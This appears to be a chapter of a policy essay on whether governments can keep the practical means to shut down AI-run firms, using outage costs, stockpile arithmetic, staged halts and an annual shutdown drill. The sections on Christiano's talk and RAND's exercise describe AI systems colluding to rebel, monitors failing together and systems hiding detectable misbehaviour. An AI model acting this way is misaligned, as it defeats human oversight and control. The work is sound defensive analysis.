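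Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare for rivals' new military capabilities, without trying to win the AI race or restrict its pace. This makes sense against a foreign attacker. But a network of data centers that can survive losing any ten sites to an enemy can also survive its own government ordering ten closed, so officials who pay for that resilience would be wise to keep the authority and the means to shut down the whole network.

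## Keep people supplied while the firms are stopped

A government may have officers outside every data center and still not dare to send them in, because hospitals order their medicines through software running there. In practice, it then can't stop the firms, even if no court or guard stands in its way. Whether it can safely stop them depends mostly on how long people can live on what is already in the warehouses and how soon they can take over the firms' work themselves.

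### How a service becomes too costly to stop

A distributor might supply 200 supermarkets and employ twelve dispatchers to decide what goes on which truck. It buys software that plans the loads, and for a year the dispatchers check the plans. They rarely find a mistake, so the company lets ten of them go. A few years later the other two have retired, the phone lists are out of date, and nobody on the staff has ever loaded a truck from a paper sheet. Then the company rebuilds its warehouse for robots, with aisles too narrow for a person. Switching off the software would have meant some overtime in the first year, but now it would empty the shelves of 200 shops, even though no law has changed and nobody decided to give up the power to stop it.

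In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same thing to happen to whole economies, through the competitive pressure that Critch describes. Once AI systems set the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up, and they hand over supply chains too large for anyone to manage. The process ends in what they call irreversible entanglement, when people have lost the skills to take back command and essential infrastructure could collapse without AI. They compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

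The passage is brief and has no figures, and its reasons don't fully support the word "irreversible". People can relearn a skill while somebody still remembers how to teach it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and brought the lessons back in the following decade, partly because it feared losing satellite navigation. The grid comparison also gives some reason for hope, since operators routinely take single power stations out of service while others cover for them.

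Some evidence suggests that interruptions are getting more expensive. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026), Splunk, a software company owned by Cisco, estimates that unplanned downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million a year each. That is up 50 percent in two years, or about 22 percent a year. Splunk sells tools for preventing downtime, so it gains from a high figure, and the estimate doesn't separate growing dependence from other causes, such as inflation.

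### What three large outages cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centers lost service. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover, largely because its software for assigning crews couldn't catch up. Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

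The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of a major database service in Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Callers to companies using Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the losses at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars.

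Amazon's engineers restored the missing address in 2 hours and 37 minutes, then spent nearly all of the remaining twelve hours restarting everything else. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not keep up with its backlog, and the engineers had no established procedure for that. They tried several remedies, then held back new requests and selectively restarted parts of the system. Recovery took this long even though they were experts working on machines they had built and had every reason to hurry.

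The largest outage of 2026 began on 12 November, when a failed network upgrade at Microsoft took down Outlook, Teams and other office software. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimates that the outage affected about 420 million people and cost them and their employers about $7 billion, according to *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (CFi.CN, 2026). That is roughly $17 per person affected. Estimated insured losses are far smaller, at $100 million to $700 million, partly because many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours.

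Most people coped with the Microsoft Outlook outage by phoning. *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* (Lotz, 2026) describes lawyers asking judges for more time and British police forces telling the public to call instead of filling in online forms. *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that patient care at a Toronto hospital network was unaffected. The worst harm came where nobody had thought of email as a safety system. Maine's courts warned that they might not have received urgent requests for protection orders. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the outage blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel and 15 guests were injured.

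### Why hours tell us little about months

People do on Friday much of the work they can't do on Thursday. The economist Kevin Sylwester doubted that anyone looking back six months later would find a dip in the November figures, provided the outage stayed an isolated event (SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026)). Scaling up the cost of the Microsoft outage therefore gives a nearly meaningless estimate for a longer halt. At $7 billion for 38 hours, a 90-day halt would cost about $400 billion, which a rich country could borrow. But losses wouldn't grow at a steady rate. Some would shrink as people found other ways to send messages, while others would hardly appear until the shops ran out of food and then become catastrophic.

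The workarounds also relied on other automated systems. Britain's Supreme Court stopped receiving emails, but its online portal still worked. In March 2026, drones hit AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to other Amazon sites after further disruption weeks later (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Halting all AI-run firms would remove many of these alternatives at once.

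In all three outages, the people who normally did the work were still employed and at their desks. An economy that had run on AI for ten years wouldn't have such workers.

### Stocks against restart time

As a rough rule, people can bear a halt if stocks last longer than it takes to restart the work by hand. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented.

Suppose a country has 14 days of food and medicine in its shops and warehouses. If its former dispatchers, pharmacists and drivers can get supplies moving again in 5 days, it has 9 days to spare. If they left those jobs long ago and training replacements takes 60 days, the country runs out 46 days before supplies start moving again.

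If restart time grows by 30 percent a year as trained people leave, and stocks shrink by 10 percent a year because good planning software lets companies hold less in reserve, the lever fails well before restarting takes 60 days.

| Years after automation begins | Days to restart by hand | Days of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 9.2 |

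By the end of the third year, the country can no longer withstand a sudden halt, even though restarting won't take 60 days until the tenth year. Nothing visible marks the change, since the shops are full and prices are probably lower than before.

The rule is too strict in one way, because people usually increase production gradually. If manual output rose steadily from zero to normal over the 60 days, the 14 days of stock would still last only until about day 16, instead of day 14. But if everyone also consumed a third less from the first day, the stock would just be enough, because output would catch up with the reduced demand after 40 days. Rationing can therefore help a great deal with food, but much less with insulin, since a diabetic can't safely take a third less. Both estimates also assume that output starts rising on the first day, and untrained people might produce nothing for the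 first few weeks.

Governments can also build up stocks. Switzerland requires importers of staples such as rice, sugar and cooking oil to keep reserves that would last the country roughly three to four months. Reserves on that scale would cover a 60-day restart, as long as people could still truck them out of the warehouses. But each service needs enough stock of its own, and some have almost none. A town's water tanks may hold a day's supply, and a grid stores very little electricity compared with what its customers use, so those services have to keep running throughout.

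### Stopping in stages

A government could therefore stop the firms in stages, which it would have to do anyway to protect the grid:

1. **List the essential services.** These would include water, electricity, food, medicine, emergency calls and basic payments, along with whatever each of them buys from AI-run firms.
2. **Separate them from the rest.** Each service gets its own computing, suppliers and accounts, so that closing a marketing company can't disable a water plant.
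3. **Put people in charge of them.** The software keeps planning deliveries, but human managers approve its decisions and trainees learn to do the work without it.
4. **Stop everything else.** Officials close firms in groups, beginning with those that sell only to other AI-run firms, and reopen a group if something essential fails.
5. **Switch the essential services to manual operation.** Each one changes over when people can restart it before its stocks run out.

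The third step makes the biggest difference. In the invented country, food would keep moving during the 60 days of training. The changeover might then take 5 days, and the 14 days of stock would cover it.

The covid lockdowns are a better precedent for this than any computer failure, because they lasted for months. In March 2020, American states decided within days which businesses could stay open. The country's output fell by roughly 8 percent in one quarter, but the taps, the power stations and most food shops kept working. The process was messy, and Pennsylvania received more than 40,000 exemption requests from businesses it had told to close. Essential workers already knew their jobs, so the states didn't have to train anybody first.

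A staged halt relies on some AI-run firms to keep feeding people while the government closes the others, which is a serious weakness. Managers with intent alignment would keep supplying food, but others could threaten to stop deliveries unless the government called off the halt. Firms would also have a reason to get onto the list of essential firms. A freight broker that expected closure could start carrying insulin at a loss, so that stopping it would endanger patients. Officials could respond by listing services instead of companies and moving the insulin to another carrier, but they would have to notice the tactic in time.

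### Are the firms too intertwined to separate?

In version 1a of Critch's story, people depend on the facilities for basic needs by the time anyone wants to shut the facilities down, and in version 1c a shutdown would mean civil war. If the story is right, the second step is impossible.

The outages give this claim some support. Nobody listing a hotel's essential services would have put office software next to the pool chemicals. The AWS failure involved several mistakes by a single company that had worked hard to keep its regions separate. Customers worldwide could not use their usual logins to reach one data service for an hour and a half, because a defect made every region check those logins in Virginia. Amazon's customer support center switched to another region as designed, but then locked customers out because another system was sending it invalid responses. Engineers also had to repair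 some of their own tools before they could continue the recovery.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI to make such surprises more common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and have little spare time or capacity. AI agents add speed and more connections, so an official with a list and a diagram would miss many of the links.

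Officials could find more of them by cutting, say, a water plant off from all outside software for an hour, then a day, then a week, and repairing whatever breaks. These tests are safe only while the connections can be restored quickly, so officials have to run them long before an emergency. Jackson argues that a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents may gain more from AI over time than one that adopted it first, which gives governments a selfish reason to begin.

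Organisations can also separate what they have joined. After American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the court began moving off Microsoft's software so that nobody could paralyse its work that way. Amazon's customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach it during the outage in Virginia. Separation is possible, but it costs money and takes planning. I think Critch's claim is believable for a government that first tries to separate the firms on the day it wants to stop them. In his stories, he doesn't explain why every government would leave it that late, though many would be tempted to because of the cost of keeping spare staff and full warehouses in good years.

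### Who would run out first

The firms also depend on people, and on this view neither could withstand a break with the other. The café in Stockholm needs human customers and baristas, and AI-run firms of 2026 need people to repair their cooling pumps and replace failed servers. CrowdStrike's customers needed technicians to visit computers in person. Even some services involving Anthropic's Claude went down with Microsoft's in November.

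But when two sides depend on each other, the side that can hold out longer has the advantage. Before the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the government had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations. The country needed coal, but these stocks and other fuels kept the electricity on for a year, and the miners, who needed their wages, went back to work without a deal.

AI-run firms would have reserves too. If people refused to make them new chips, most of their existing chips would keep working for years, and people would run out of food long before the chips wore out. Refusing repairs would work much faster, because a large data center could start to fail within days or weeks if nobody fixed its cooling or power supply.

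The firms' dependence on people would end in stages. They would stop needing human customers once they sold mainly to one another, as in Critch's production web, and most human staff once robots could load trucks and lay cable. They would still need people for repairs until robots could also maintain the data centers, the power plants and other robots, with enough spare parts to outlast a strike. From then on, the firms could run for years without people, who would depend on them for food.

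## Check who would carry out the order, and whether they still can

Even a country with full warehouses needs people to carry out the order to stop. A shareholder vote has no effect until a bank clerk blocks the company's payments, nor does a minister's order to cut power until an operator opens a breaker. If the clerk or operator refuses, someone has to force them, and much the same people would have to do this for every lever.

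| Lever | Who carries out the order | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Bank staff and the cloud provider | A court rules against them, and its officers enforce the ruling |
| Land | Building inspectors | Police stop the construction |
| Electricity | Grid and pipeline operators | Police escort an engineer to the breaker or the valve |
| Chips | Factory managers and customs officers | Police close the plant or hold the shipment |
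| Seizure | Police or soldiers | Nothing, unless other police or soldiers are willing to act |

In August 1991, hardliners who held most of the Soviet Union's high offices tried to take power and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The plotters' offices didn't help them once troops refused their orders.

### What a shared dependence costs

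Suppose a government has three levers, and each works with probability 0.6. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one works with probability of about 0.94. Now suppose all three depend on the same officers, who act with probability 0.6, and nothing else can go wrong. The levers then all work or all fail together, so the probability that at least one works is 0.6.

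| Number of levers | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if all need the same officers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

A government in the right-hand column would gain a lot from a second group of people who could act without the first, but nothing from a law that creates a sixth lever. If each group independently had a 0.6 probability of acting, the probability that at least one acts would rise from 0.6 to 0.84.

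Real levers fall between the two columns, because many people obey a lawful order without police enforcement. If there is an even chance that the grid operator obeys without it, and the police have to step in otherwise, the electricity lever works with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Sharing officers can even help when a halt needs several levers at once, such as cutting both the grid power and the gas to one campus. If each lever has a 0.6 probability of working, the probability that both work is 0.36 when they are independent and 0.6 when they depend on the same officers.

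Software can link the levers in the same way. If the control room, the customs service and the police all plan their work with one company's AI model, a fault in that model can hold up all of them. CrowdStrike's update similarly disrupted organisations that had little in common except their supplier.

### Why governments have needed people

Whether officers would act for the public depends partly on whom their government needs. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have kept institutions on their side partly deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without them.

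Governments have needed people's taxes, labour and military service. In 2024, income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the government loses money when people are too ill to work. It also needs clerks and inspectors, who can stall, resign or talk to a newspaper, and soldiers who are willing to fire. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

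Automation weakens citizens' hold on their government. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little when its citizens fall ill or go on strike. Software and drones can replace the clerks and soldiers who might refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd. Elections may continue, but a government would have much less to fear from ignoring the results.

People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to fail, because companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and each success will bring in more money to spend. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, so they think intent alignment won't be enough. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

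If they are right, a government could lose its reason to use the levers while it was still able to use them. Suppose AI-run firms paid 70 percent of a country's taxes. The police could still close the data centers, but the treasury would then lose most of the tax revenue that pays them.

Oil states are a rough test, since their governments also depend on income that takes few workers to produce. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their government never stopped needing them in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

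### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The strongest published reply is researcher Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence once their work has no value, but he doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the top AI companies, and if alignment has been solved, they can have truthful AI advisers to tell them where events are heading. Davidson asks why such a small group would compete so hard that its own members lost control. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and governments can regulate companies.

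Davidson guesses that a scenario where all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects a slow process to leave time for a response, during which millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. He thinks they would probably either solve it or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, which is a different danger.

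Defenders of the original argument answer that the person at the top of an institution often serves it more than commands it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how much. An AI system that works for a ministry may be loyal to the ministry and treat the minister's approval as a formality. If it were loyal to a president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

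The British crown is a mixed precedent. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was deposed in 1688, so the kings gave up much of their power under force or the threat of it. But no monarch has vetoed an act of Parliament since 1708, and after that the crown lost most of its remaining domestic power without bloodshed.

Davidson has the better case on whether everyone would lose power. But the outcome he expects is still bad for someone who wants the firms stopped, because nobody could make a president with an obedient automated police force close the data centers, even though he could close every one in the country in a day. Human officers can refuse a tyrant's order as well as a lawful one, and automating them also removes that check.

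He also made the best case he could for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Customers come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most buyers treat the warnings as an attack on their way of life. Leaders in this scenario could have honest advisers but wouldn't want them, which would also undercut Shulman's expectation that well-advised governments would step in.

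### When AI systems do the policing

In a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world where enforcement is even more automated. AI systems run the factories and data centers, write most of the code and handle complicated lawsuits. Because events move too fast for people to follow, AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. They do ordinary law enforcement and would fight any war that broke out.

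Christiano doesn't think this is bad in itself. His hopeful futures also include a stage at which good AI systems keep bad ones in check by opposing them or reporting them to people. The danger is that many systems trained in similar ways could share the same fault, in which case the AI police would fail along with the firms they were supposed to control.

He compares the situation to a coup. As long as each system expects the others to side with people, rebelling would fail and all of them behave well, but if each expects the others to rebel, all of them may join in. Suppose a system would lose nine times as much from a failed attempt as it would gain from a successful one. Joining then makes sense only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90 percent. A war that disrupted human oversight could raise its estimate from 50 to 95 percent, and it would switch sides even though its goals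 had not changed.

This makes a good record less reassuring. Training can make the problem worse. When people punish a system for a small offence, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid only the offences that people can detect and correct. Christiano didn't know which it would learn.

He called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of outcomes like these in the tens of percent. He expected that if the problem was real, experiments would probably show it clearly in advance. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every system trained by deep learning had turned on them at once in 2023. The argument is therefore about what happens after governments hand over enforcement, and governments can still decide how much of it to hand over.

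### What officials did in an exercise

In Robot Insurgency, RAND's National Security Council exercise, players had to decide whom to act against and then find someone who could do it. Each of the four groups had two hours. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues published the results in October 2025.

The exercise opened with an attack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

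- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case China moved on Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI system had done it on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask it to cooperate closely at the same time, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers the attackers might have entered.

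In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they said the government was poor at this. They lacked a detailed list of what to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies that made the machines, some of them abroad. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too, so the order might never have arrived.

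Four short games aren't enough to estimate how likely such a crisis is, or how often a real government would fail. The players' pessimism came partly from the scenario, in which the agents were everywhere before anyone could respond. The exercise is better evidence about preparation. People who had held senior posts looked for a plan, a list and a way to shut down selected machines, and said the United States had none of these ready.

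Other governments have begun to practise as well. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. But the exercise was a discussion, so it couldn't test whether a circuit breaker would open.

### Who would want to give the order?

Officers also need someone in office who is willing to give the order, and in November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should keep deciding. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. They reason, much as advocates of self-driving cars do, that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, it becomes irrational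 to keep people in charge. Davidson likewise thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI.

Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views, but also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

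Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for *Newsweek* that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The named executives mostly agree on the central question. Altman has called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei also rejects handing over government.

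Amodei's distinction is hard to apply in a police station. Software that assigns officers to shifts is only completing a task. But if nobody at the station can assign them without it, its output determines whether a shutdown order gets carried out, even though no legislature voted to give it that power.

People may also give up the levers because they think they have no choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball wants them to reject it. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that AI companies say only the government can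 slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say the race with China leaves them no choice.

An official who believes this has little reason to pay for a control room that may never be used. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how even officials who value the means to act could lose it. Each emergency pulls analysts and money out of prevention, until nobody is left who could rebuild it. After 15 to 20 years in his simulation, people's capacity to contest AI decisions has fallen too low to recover. The usual safeguards delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real institutions. But his remedy, a prevention budget that emergencies can't touch, would suit anyone trying to preserve the means to act.

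### A yearly check

A government can find out whether its levers work by testing them every year:

1. List every large data center, who owns it and where its power comes from, including gas lines, generators and batteries.
2. Name the official who may order it to stop and the law that allows this.
3. Name the people who would act, down to the shift, and every AI tool they would need.
4. Time a drill, from the official's order to the last step. Cut the power for real at a few sites and rehearse everything but the final switch at the others.
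5. Record how much computing stopped. Measure this at the servers, because a campus running on diesel looks switched off from the utility's side of the meter.

The officers should do the drill twice, once with their AI tools and once without, to see what people could do alone. If Christiano is right, AI systems that cooperate in a hundred drills might not cooperate in a real halt, when they would have more to gain by refusing.

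An auditor who answers to the legislature should run the check, because a ministry has a strong incentive to rate itself well. The auditor might publish only the totals, since the full list of sites would be useful to saboteurs.

Here is how the check might turn out in two invented places, Aldmark and Corvane.

| | Aldmark | Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and owners | 12 sites, all with a known human owner | 30 sites, 4 of them with no owner anyone can trace |
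| Power in use | 1,800 MW, of which 1,500 MW comes from the grid | 6,000 MW, of which 2,400 MW comes from the grid |
| Official and law | Energy minister, under a law on electricity and gas | Governor, under a law on electricity only |
| People who act | 25 grid and gas engineers, with police in reserve | 6 grid engineers and 300 police |
| AI tools they need | None | Police dispatch software that runs at one of the 30 sites |
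| Time without AI tools | 4 hours | 31 hours |
| Computing stopped | 90% | 25% |

Corvane has five times as many police officers as it would need to carry out the order, provided they could find the sites. When the drill cut power to the site that hosts their dispatch software, the police lost their maps and rosters and spent most of a day telephoning each other. Corvane's law also doesn't cover gas plants, so they would keep running. A printed list of addresses and an amendment that covers gas would help Corvane more than 300 extra officers.

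Aldmark did better mainly because its engineers can act without the police, so it has two groups that could carry out an order. It still missed a tenth of the computing, at a site whose new solar panels and batteries nobody had added to the list. Aldmark is also smaller, and a firm that lost its servers there could rent others in Corvane.

One good result says little about next year. The auditor should compare each check with the last and look for signs that a lever is weakening:

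- The drill takes longer, although there are no more sites than before.
- On-site power grows faster than the power a utility can cut.
- Trained staff leave and nobody replaces them, so fewer people can finish the drill without AI tools.
- The company that supplies the police with software also manages the firms they would have to close.
- AI-run firms pay a growing share of the taxes that fund the people who would stop them.
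- The post of the official who may give the order stays empty for months.
- Ministers postpone the drill because even an hour's interruption has become too expensive.

The last sign is the most serious, because a government that can't tolerate a one-hour test at a few sites is unlikely to order a halt at every site.
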